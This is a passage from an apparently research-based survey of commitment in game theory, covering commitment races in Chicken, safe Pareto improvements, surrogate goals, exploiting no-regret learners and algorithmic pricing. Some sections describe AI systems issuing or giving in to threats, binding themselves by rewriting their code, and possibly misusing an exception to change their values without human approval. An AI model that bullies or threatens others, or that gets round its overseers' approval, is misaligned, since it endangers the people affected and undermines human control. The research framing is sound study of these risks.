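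*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which player 2 chooses whether to keep a coin or give it to player 1, who can then destroy them both whatever player 2 chose. Without contracts, player 1's threat to do so unless it gets the coin isn't credible, so player 2 keeps the coin. If player 1 can deploy a contract that triggers the destruction unless player 1 receives the coin, player 2 hands it over and gets nothing in return.

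They also analyse two escrow systems that hold a payment while a buyer and seller complete a trade. In one, the seller can use an additional contract to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and the buyer loses its deposit. The other system resists such attacks. A commitment device that works well on its own can therefore become unsafe when its users can make other commitments.

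Landis and Schwartzbach describe earlier work in which the victim is a miner, who decides which transactions go into the next block of a blockchain. The first user to commit can get its transaction included for free and force the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit, but the miner loses its fees.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A computer can check this efficiently for two-player games where players see all earlier moves, but the problem is intractable in general. If a game is resilient when a certain number of players can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can. These results come from mathematical models without transaction fees, but Landis and Schwartzbach warn that contracts already in use on major blockchains may be vulnerable.

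Like CliqueBot, the attacker's contract can check whether another player has deployed one exact text and carry out its threat if they haven't, so it doesn't need to analyze what other contracts do. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also note that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage in their model, because a player who doesn't want to commit can deploy an empty one.

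## What happens when several players rush to commit?

In most of the games so far, only one player could commit, or the rules fixed who committed first. If every player can commit and nobody controls the order, each may try to commit before the others. The standard example is Chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. In the version below, each player either yields or holds its course.

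| | Yield | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Hold** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Yielding gives a player 1 instead of 0 if the other holds, and holding gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other yields. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in each of which one player holds and the other yields. A player who visibly commits to holding gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so each player wants to be the one who commits.

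If both players choose without seeing the other's choice, the game also has an equilibrium in which each holds half the time. They then collide a quarter of the time, and each earns 2 on average whether it yields or holds, less than the 3 it would get if both yielded.

A player who can see the other's choice may do even worse. Suppose everyone knows that player 2 will see player 1's choice and then respond in its own best interest. Player 1 commits to holding, so player 2 yields and gets a payoff of 1. If player 1 had known that player 2 couldn't look, both would have chosen without seeing the other's choice, and player 2 could have expected a payoff of 2.

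### Choosing when to move

The economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky introduced a simple model of this contest in 1990. Each player moves in exactly one of two periods. If one moves early and the other waits, the one who waits sees the other's move before choosing. If both move in the same period, neither sees the other's move before choosing. *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) works out which equilibria of an ordinary game survive when players can choose their timing in this way.

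The even-odds equilibrium of Chicken doesn't survive when players can commit early. If one player will commit early to holding or yielding at even odds, the other does better to wait, then yield to a holder and hold against a yielder, which earns 2.5 on average. If both plan to wait and then choose at even odds, each would do better to commit early to holding, which earns 4. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that a mixed equilibrium survives only if no player could gain by being the sole leader.

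Both pure equilibria survive, with one player committing early to holding while the other waits and then yields. Since the players are in identical positions, the model gives no basis for predicting which of them will lead. They may therefore randomize their timing as well as their moves. In one equilibrium, each player commits early to holding two-thirds of the time and otherwise waits, and if both wait, each holds or yields with equal probability. Committing earns 4 in the third of games where the other player waits, an average of 1.33. Waiting earns 1 when the other player commits and an average of 2 when both wait, which also averages 1.33. The players collide in about 47% of games. The chance to commit early has lowered the average payoff from 2 to 1.33.

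The fear that others will commit at the same time can also stop anyone from trying to lead. In the first section's duopoly, a firm that commits to 6 units earns 18 if its rival waits, but if both firms commit to 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If each firm expects the other to commit immediately to the Cournot output of 4 units, it can do no better than produce 4 too. Each then earns 16, even though either would earn more as the only leader. Van Damme and Hurkens show that every pure equilibrium of the original game can remain an equilibrium outcome in this way when players are able to commit early.

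They consider some of these outcomes fragile. If both firms were sure of producing 4 units in the second period, each would want to commit to 6 in the first. They call an equilibrium "commitment robust" if no player has such an incentive. None of the three equilibria in Chicken is commitment robust, because in each at least one player gets less than the payoff of 4 that a sole leader would get.

Even when players want the same thing, letting them choose when to commit may not lead them to the best outcome. Suppose both get 2 if they choose A together, 1 if they choose B together and 0 if they differ. Any sole leader would choose A. But a player who expects the other to commit to B immediately should also choose B, so both choosing B is an equilibrium, and it passes several standard tests for ruling out implausible equilibria. Van Damme and Hurkens could eliminate it only with solution concepts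 that treat equilibrium as the end point of an adjustment process.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

A negotiator who vows never to accept less than a certain price may later find a way to back down. The economists Vincent Crawford (1982) and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) studied bargaining in which attempted commitments can fail. In a version of Chicken, unreliable commitments can draw more players into the race to commit, so they do not necessarily make it less dangerous.

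Suppose each attempt to commit to holding succeeds with a certain probability, independently of the other player's attempt. An uncommitted player sees whether the other is committed and, if so, yields. If neither is committed, they choose without knowing each other's choice, and their payoffs average 2.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Payoff from trying if the other tries | Payoff from not trying if the other tries | Payoff from trying if the other doesn't |
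|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 2.06 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| **50%** | 1.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| **60%** | 1.52 | 1.40 | 3.20 |
| **80%** | 0.88 | 1.20 | 3.60 |

When attempts succeed less than two-thirds of the time, a player does better by trying to commit, whether or not the other does, because the other's attempt may fail and a player whose own attempt fails can still get out of the way. But if the success rate is between one-third and two-thirds, both players try and each gets less than the 2 they would get if neither tried. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which trying to commit is defecting.

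Below one-third, both players gain slightly, because attempts to commit succeed often enough to settle some disputes, but both rarely succeed at once. Above two-thirds, choosing whether to try is itself a game of Chicken.

### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could be drawn into races to commit, with disastrous results. The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to a credible threat themselves unless this would damage their reputation too much.

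This argument depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in time. Two rivals can each reason about the other long before they meet. If one fixes its policy before working out what the other will do, the other has to adapt when it learns of that policy. An agent can therefore lose by learning more, like the player in Chicken who can look first. All the agents would benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each has a reason to commit sooner, while it still knows little.

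An agent might even make a general commitment before it has any particular rival in mind. One way is to become "updateless", which means following the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once.

In his main example, two AI systems each decide early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

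Two reasonable standards for dividing a resource can clash. Suppose A and B can share 10 units, but A has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of their maximum, so A gets 3.33 and B gets 6.67. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their claims add up to 11.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully.

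Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that an intelligent system would foresee this outcome and choose a better commitment. He answered that the pressure to be early pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He replied that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, might be harder to retaliate against and might care less about its reputation. He also mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

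He described these claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. They do not come with a formal model or an estimate of how often races would occur.

### Would conditional commitments prevent collisions?

An agent could commit to holding unless it finds that the other has already committed to holding. Two agents with this policy might avoid colliding, but an agent that knows its rival has this policy can commit to holding unconditionally and get 4. In a research agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, likewise says that an AI might refuse to make its demand revocable because it fears that others would respond by demanding more.

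*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which programs that read each other perfectly can still fail to coordinate. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to person 1 and 1 to person 2, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0.

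Suppose each person expects the other to submit a program that insists on its owner's favorite slot but gives way to a program that never budges. Each person's best response is to submit a program that never budges. If both do so, there is no meeting. The ability to read code doesn't help, because each person must choose a program before knowing which one the other will submit.

### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

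Another possible defense is to make early commitment unprofitable. Suppose a player in Chicken holds slightly more than a quarter of the time against an opponent who has committed to holding. The committed player then averages a little less than 3, so it would have done better by agreeing that both should yield. The player who resists gets about 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get by yielding, but it might not have to accept this loss often if others know its policy in advance.

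Like the mixed threats discussed earlier, this policy works only if the other player takes it into account before committing. A player who committed without considering it will hold firm anyway, and the two players will collide about a quarter of the time. The other player might also have a policy of refusing to back down when someone resists its demands, for the same reason.

In later comments, Kokotajlo made a similar proposal, that an AI could check each plan for signs that someone was exploiting it and reject any plan that failed. A critic replied that this deters only those who respond to incentives, and a would-be exploiter may have committed itself to an aggressive demand for fear of losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo agreed that such opponents could still hurt an agent that never gives in, even though they would gain nothing by doing so.

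Whether an aggressive commitment helps a player therefore depends on how the other players respond. In Chicken, a committed player gets 4 if the other player gives in and 0 otherwise. Committing beats the 2 it could expect from choosing blind only if more than half of the players it meets give in. Kokotajlo made the same point in general terms, and added that AI systems probably won't start out caring only about consequences unless someone builds them that way, and may have learned some defenses against exploitation.

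### How quickly could an AI commit?

The race also depends on commitments being quick to make and easy to verify, and most of the devices in the previous section are neither. This is a good reason to doubt that present-day agents could gain much by racing, but it applies less to future systems that might be able to prove what they will do.

Commitments can still do harm when verification is slow. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment.

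The same thing can happen in Chicken when only one player is committed. Suppose one player commits to holding, and the other sees the commitment half the time and yields. The rest of the time, the other player holds or yields with equal probability. The two then collide a quarter of the time. The committed player gets 3 on average, so it gains less from committing than if the other player always saw the commitment and yielded, which would give it 4.

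*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if agents can inspect each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments could become more credible and therefore more attractive. It also notes that inspection could help agents verify cooperative commitments.

Kokotajlo was more hopeful in later comments than in his original argument, though he still counted the problem among his top priorities. He suggested that an AI could put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good bargaining policy, and that it could learn from how human societies have used oaths and shared ideas of fairness. He doubted that any simple decision rule would perform well and thought a wise person with good tools might do better than all the standard rules.

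Another participant pointed out that people often give in to threats, and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might do the same. Kokotajlo accepted that systems that defer to people would be only about as good at handling threats as people are. He compared the situation to kidnapping, which is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. The comparison assumes that AI systems would have something like a government above them, which is uncertain if they are the most powerful parties around.

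### Making a collision less costly

Players who can't agree on who should yield may still be able to agree on what happens if nobody does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, study players who hand a game to delegates and can jointly change the delegates' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off no matter how the delegates would have played the original game, so the players don't have to predict that play.

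Suppose the players in Chicken agree to settle any collision at 1, 1 instead of 0, 0. If each delegate still holds half the time, a quarter of the games end in collision. Each player gets 1 more in those games, so the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

This works only if the softer outcome doesn't make the delegates bolder. A delegate that takes the new payoffs at face value has no reason to yield, because it gets 1 against a holder whether it holds or yields, and against a yielder it gets 4 by holding and only 3 by yielding. If both delegates think this way, every game ends in a collision and each player gets 1, half of what they averaged before the agreement. Even if the delegates sometimes yield, the players average less than 2, and so do worse than before, once the delegates hold more than about 62% of the time.

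Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having the delegates treat the new outcome as if it were as bad as the old one. In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each has a commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country always does better by raising an army, so by default both commissions raise one, and war follows if both demand the desert. The countries instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

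| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For the commissions, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one with armies, so they should make the same demands. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries also benefit at any other odds, unless the commissions never both demand the desert, in which case nothing changes.

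The argument assumes that the delegates ignore strictly dominated actions, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5 against an armed neighbor, which would get 5. Such conditional instructions can form a program equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under their assumptions, so doing so may be impractical in large games.

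### Agreements that outsiders can check

It may be hard to prove that a delegate treats a harmless outcome as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that rely only on promises whose violation others could detect by watching the game. Courts or a loss of reputation could then enforce these promises, and the players wouldn't need delegates.

In the main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2. Each country can also claim the other's part of the seaway, which is never in its interest but makes some further outcomes possible.

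The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip, and they reveal their choices together. The words have no direct effect, but the countries have promised to carry out a lottery over real actions for each combination. They choose the lotteries so that an outcome worth *v* to a country in the original game is worth 0.6*v* + 2 in the token game. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, 2 becomes 3.2, and 0 becomes 2. The paper lists the payoff when both write "navy" as −5.5, but the formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve with an even chance of fighting or joint control.

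No country is worse off in any case. The incentives have the same structure as before, so the countries should write down what they would otherwise have done.

A token game of this kind cannot improve the version of Chicken used here. When one player holds and the other yields, they get 4 and 1, and neither can get more without the other getting less, so the payoffs in those two outcomes have to stay the same. Fixing them also fixes the scale of the payoffs, so a collision must still be worth 0. The seaway game can be improved because the countries' combined payoff is only 5 when one navy prevails, while the extra actions allow a total of 7.

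If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can replace only the bad outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever the game, without its dominated actions, still has an outcome that could be made better for someone without making it worse for anyone else. Settling collisions in Chicken at 1, 1 is one example. Proving what one would have done is difficult, since a player might exaggerate its willingness to hold.

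### Would each player want to take part?

A player may be reluctant to adopt a change even if everyone would benefit once they had all adopted it. Others might bargain harder against a player who is willing to settle, or the players might propose different settlements and then have to bargain over which one to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues address both problems for players who submit programs that can read each other's code.

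Each player's program starts with a default policy. If the defaults would lead to a collision or another wasteful outcome, each program produces a list of outcomes it would accept instead. The list can depend on the other program, and every outcome on it must be at least as good for both players as the default result. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

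In Chicken, the outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other include (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4). The lowest payoff either player gets in any such outcome is 1, which is what it would get by conceding fully. Player 1's list of outcomes it will accept after a collision can therefore include every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 would get no more from these than by yielding, so the list gives it no new reason to hold. If player 2 makes its list the same way, only (1, 1) is on both lists, and the players settle there.

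DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program of this kind, and that no player then ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully. The players' beliefs about each other's programs don't have to be correct, and they don't have to agree in advance on a fair outcome. But the result does require the following:

- The programs can read each other exactly, and the players choose them independently.
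- Each player is certain that others won't treat it more harshly for being willing to settle, or for adding the outcomes described above to its list.
- A player who expects the same payoff from two programs picks the one that accepts more settlements.
- If adding outcomes to the overlap only adds ones that are at least as good for everyone as the previous settlement, the new settlement is also at least as good for everyone.

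The guarantee is a minimum, and it can be lower than what the players would have averaged without any agreement. If the prospect of settling at 1, 1 makes both players in Chicken hold every time, each gets its guaranteed 1, but would have averaged 2 if both had chosen independently at random, with even odds. The second assumption is meant to rule out this response. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the players don't always have an incentive to accept anything better than the minimum, so the guarantee can't be raised in general.

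The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, has since found a weakness in the published program. The program offers the fallback to any program of the same general type, however aggressively that other program bargains, so the other player has little to lose by pushing harder. The Center expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed the details.

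### How early decisions could rule out an agreement

One question on the Center's agenda is how people or early AI systems might accidentally make safe Pareto improvements impossible. For example, they might remove the other side's incentive to take part. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart has agreed to settle conflicts less destructively, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that no such agreement was possible. The AI has already raised its demand because it expects an agreement, so the counterpart's own decision to take part doesn't raise it. Researchers disagree about whether a counterpart should object to this.

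Timing matters especially for surrogate goals, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. An AI's designer gives it an extra goal so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of something the designer really values. If the threat is carried out, the real loss is much smaller. The AI must be just as likely to give in as before, or the threatener would have no reason to switch targets. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal still has something at stake when it decides how much to risk. A developer could therefore lose the opportunity by acting too late as well as by committing too hastily.

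Early decisions could also prevent an AI from carrying out an agreement that everyone wants. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems sensible. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI with bad intentions might claim that it applied.

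The agenda also sets out tests for current AI models. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, overlook safe Pareto improvements that would clearly help, or reason about them incorrectly. It plans to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It will also test whether explaining safe Pareto improvements to a model improves its behavior.

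When it published the agenda, the Center had a preliminary example of such a test. Its staff had found that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts, even with a lot of background material, but they called this evidence anecdotal. The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much it can learn from the results about future systems. It also warns that training models to avoid these failures could backfire by making them delay commitments that would have helped.

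## Can a fixed policy lead a player that learns?

A player can become the leader without announcing anything. If it keeps its policy fixed while the other player keeps adjusting, the other player ends up responding as a follower would to a commitment. The other player learns about the policy from its own payoffs, so it doesn't have to read a contract or inspect code.

### How a learner finds out what it faces

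Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner has done. It is the total payoff the learner would have received from the best single action in hindsight, minus the total it actually received. If the leader plays *aₜ* and the learner plays *bₜ* in round *t*, then after *T* rounds

regret = max over *b* of Σ *u₂(aₜ, b)* − Σ *u₂(aₜ, bₜ)*.

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other player does. Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm of this kind, gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight.

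Suppose such a learner is the column player in Conitzer's game.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader plays U 49% of the time in every round without announcing this. R then earns the learner 0.02 more on average than L, so each round of L adds 0.02 to the learner's regret. A learner whose regret is at most *r* can therefore play L in at most 50*r* rounds. Since *r* grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds with L shrinks towards zero and the leader's average payoff approaches 2.49. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for all two-player repeated games.

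The bound also shows how long the leader may have to wait. The table gives the leader's lowest possible average payoff if the learner's regret after *T* rounds is at most √*T*, a typical rate for good algorithms.

| Leader plays U | Learner's loss from L | 10,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **49%** | 0.02 | 1.49 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| **45%** | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.45 |
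| **Never** | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A leader that expects to play only 10,000 rounds should leave the learner a margin wider than 0.02, because a learner takes a long time to detect a small difference.

### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative always matches or beats. Without that assumption, the leader might be unable to make the reply it wants strictly better for the learner than the others, as in the altered version of Conitzer's game where the follower also gets 1 when D meets L.

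The leader can do better still against many common algorithms. Multiplicative weights and several others are "mean-based", meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. The game below is a version of Deng and colleagues' example.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid. If it commits to playing Bottom exactly half the time, it averages 0 when the learner plays Right. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0.

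Now suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The table shows the total payoff the learner would have earned from playing each action throughout those 1,000 rounds.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| **505** | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| **1,000** | −495 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that plays the action with the highest total chooses Left for about 505 rounds and Right for the remaining 495. Mid is the better reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but it scored so poorly in the first half that its total stays behind until the very end. The leader gets 2 in each of the 495 rounds with Right, an average of 0.99 per round over the whole game.

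The learner has no regret here, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. But it would have earned 495 more by playing Mid in the rounds where it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing the learner's total with what it would have earned if it had replaced each action with the best single substitute in all the rounds where it played that action. An algorithm has no swap regret if this difference also grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

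Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the frequencies of the leader's actions form a mixed strategy. Because the learner has no swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture. The leader therefore did about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to the mixture and the learner had replied with Right, which by definition earns the leader at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true of the rounds where the learner played any other action.

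If the learner has only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret, so a leader cannot average more than 2.5 against a no-regret learner in Conitzer's game. Suppose the leader tries to beat this limit by playing U 40% of the time for 1,000 rounds, which puts the learner's total payoff from R 200 ahead of its total from L, and then playing U 60% of the time until that lead is gone. The learner keeps playing R for another 1,000 rounds. The leader earns 2.4 per round in the first half and 2.6 in the second, for an average of 2.5.

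*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning algorithm that doesn't prevent swap regret, there is some game in which a leader can get much more than its Stackelberg value. A learner can protect itself, because researchers have long known how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret.

The leader's guarantee is weaker when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value. The learners' choices can become correlated through their shared history, so the leader is guaranteed only what it would get if they responded to its commitment by playing a correlated equilibrium.

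### Finding the right policy

Planning how to exploit a mean-based learner can be very hard computationally. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, study a leader that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of what the best sequence of actions earns. The problem stays hard even if the leader can use mixed actions, which make the best one-shot commitment easy to compute.

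The proof turns a hard problem about networks, finding a large set of points with no two joined by a line, into a game. For each point it selects, the leader first builds up the record of one of the learner's actions and then profits from it, much as it did with Top and Bottom. If it selects two joined points, other actions become attractive to the learner and limit the leader's reward. The games in the proof grow with the number of rounds, so the result doesn't rule out good plans for small games. Zero-sum games are easier because the leader can play a best response to the learner's current mixture in each round, and the total reward it misses is no greater than the learner's regret.

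A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment, and a learner with a long memory can unintentionally mislead it. In the example above, the leader would see R for 1,000 rounds after moving to 60% and might conclude that R is the learner's best response to those odds. Letchford and colleagues' search method for unknown payoffs sets this problem aside by assuming that each reply is a best response to the current commitment alone.

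The learner's owner can also mislead the leader on purpose. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan about auctions in which people let no-regret algorithms bid for them. The bidders can bring about collusive outcomes by misreporting to their own algorithms how much they value an item.

The same trick works in Conitzer's game, where a follower can hold the leader to 2.1 by giving false replies, as described earlier. The owner can get almost the same result by telling its algorithm that L is worth 9 against U, instead of 1, because the algorithm then settles on R only if the leader plays U less than 10% of the time. Knowing about the lie would not help the leader, because it still has to play against the algorithm as it is. The owner in effect becomes the leader by fixing the algorithm's goal first, like the firm owner who gives a manager a bonus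 for every unit sold.

### A slow retailer can lead a fast one

In online retail, the fixed policy may be a price that a shop changes only once a week. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from Amazon, CVS, Target, Walgreens and Walmart between April 2018 and October 2019. They don't say which retailer is which. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. After one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next 72 hours. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

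In Brown and MacKay's model, the slower firm is the leader. It knows that its rival will see its price and respond before it can change that price again. The earlier example of price competition, in which each firm's sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's, shows the effect. Let α be the share of the week during which the fast firm can respond to the slow firm's current price *p*. The fast firm's best response is (4 + *p*)/2. At the start of the week both firms set prices at the same time, so the slow firm takes the rival's opening price *q* as given and maximizes

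(1 − α) *p*(4 − *p* + *q*) + α *p*(6 − *p*/2).

In equilibrium *q* is also (4 + *p*)/2, which gives *p* = 12/(3 − α). If one firm sets prices weekly and the other daily, α is 6/7.

| | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both weekly** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **One weekly, one daily** | 5.60 | 4.80 | 17.92 | 23.04 |
| **One weekly, one instant** | 6 | 5 | 18 | 25 |

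If both firms switched to daily pricing, both prices would return to 4, so the difference in speed raises prices. Once one firm is faster, the other earns more by staying slow than by catching up. Both firms would rather follow, unlike the players in the previous section's commitment races, who each wanted to lead, and the slower firm leads because it can't respond.

Brown and MacKay calibrated a larger version of the model to their data and estimated that differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5%, raise profits by 10% and lower consumer surplus by 4%, compared with simultaneous pricing. These figures rely on a simulation, because nobody has observed a market in which all five retailers set prices at the same time. The much larger price gaps between the retailers may partly reflect other differences, such as how loyal their customers are. Brown and MacKay compared packs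 of different sizes and found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the gaps.

### A fast retailer that also keeps its rule

The fast firm in that model can't commit beyond the current period, so it acts as the follower. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) give the fast firm an algorithm that stays in place for many periods. The firm's rival cares only about current-period profit, which rules out ordinary collusion.

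Suppose nobody in the price example will pay more than 10, and the fast firm can react instantly. Its algorithm charges 8 as long as the rival charges 10, and otherwise charges the most profitable price against the rival's. The rival earns 20 by charging 10. At any other price, it is in the position of an ordinary price leader and can earn at most 18, so it charges 10 and the fast firm earns 48. If the firms had colluded by both charging 10, each would have earned only 40.

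To do this, the fast firm needs speed so that it can punish the rival within the period. It also needs commitment, because otherwise it would cut its price from 8 to 7, which earns 49 while the rival charges 10. The rival would then earn only 10, so it would stop charging that much.

The rival doesn't need to know about the algorithm. Suppose it experiments with small price changes and keeps those that raise its profit. If both firms charge 4 and the fast firm's price is fixed, the rival's profit falls from 16 to 15 when it raises its price to 5. If the fast firm always matches the rival's price instead, the rival's sales stay at 4 and its profit rises to 20. To the rival, customers don't seem to mind higher prices, so it keeps raising its own. When Brown and MacKay simulated a rival that learned which prices to charge, play quickly converged to the outcome their theory predicts.

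### High prices without threats

Both of these algorithms react to the rival's price, so a regulator could ask whether they contain a threat. Many economists count high prices as collusion only if firms sustain them with rewards and punishments. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can approach the monopoly level without punishment.

In their main model, two sellers offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1, customers buy from the cheaper one, and total sales don't depend on the price. A monopolist would charge 1. If the sellers choose simultaneously from a grid of 100 prices, competition pushes equilibrium prices down to 0.02 or less. In the repeated game, one seller uses a no-regret learner and the other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, ignoring everything its rival does. (They call the learner's owner the leader because it deploys its algorithm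 first, but in the terms used here the seller with the fixed distribution leads.)

Suppose the fixed seller picks its price completely at random. A learner that charges *p* makes a sale with probability 1 − *p*, so it does best by charging 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The fixed seller makes the sale whenever its own price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average, half as much as the learner it leads. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far more than under competition.

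A better distribution raises prices further. Suppose the fixed seller never charges less than 0.37, and its price exceeds any value *p* between 0.37 and 1 with probability 0.37/*p*. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at every price from 0.37 up to just below 1. Putting slightly more weight on the highest price makes the learner prefer to charge almost 1. The fixed seller undercuts the learner about 63% of the time, at an average price of 0.58, and the learner sells at nearly 1 the rest of the time. Each earns about 0.37, and customers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distributions for grids of up to 200 prices and found about the same payoffs. The general guarantee they proved for random pricing is much weaker, at only about 1% of monopoly revenue.

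If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to another algorithm. The fixed seller already gets its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can get from such a learner, and a learner with no regret does nearly as well as possible against a fixed distribution. High prices are therefore an equilibrium in which both sellers are optimizing and neither threatens the other.

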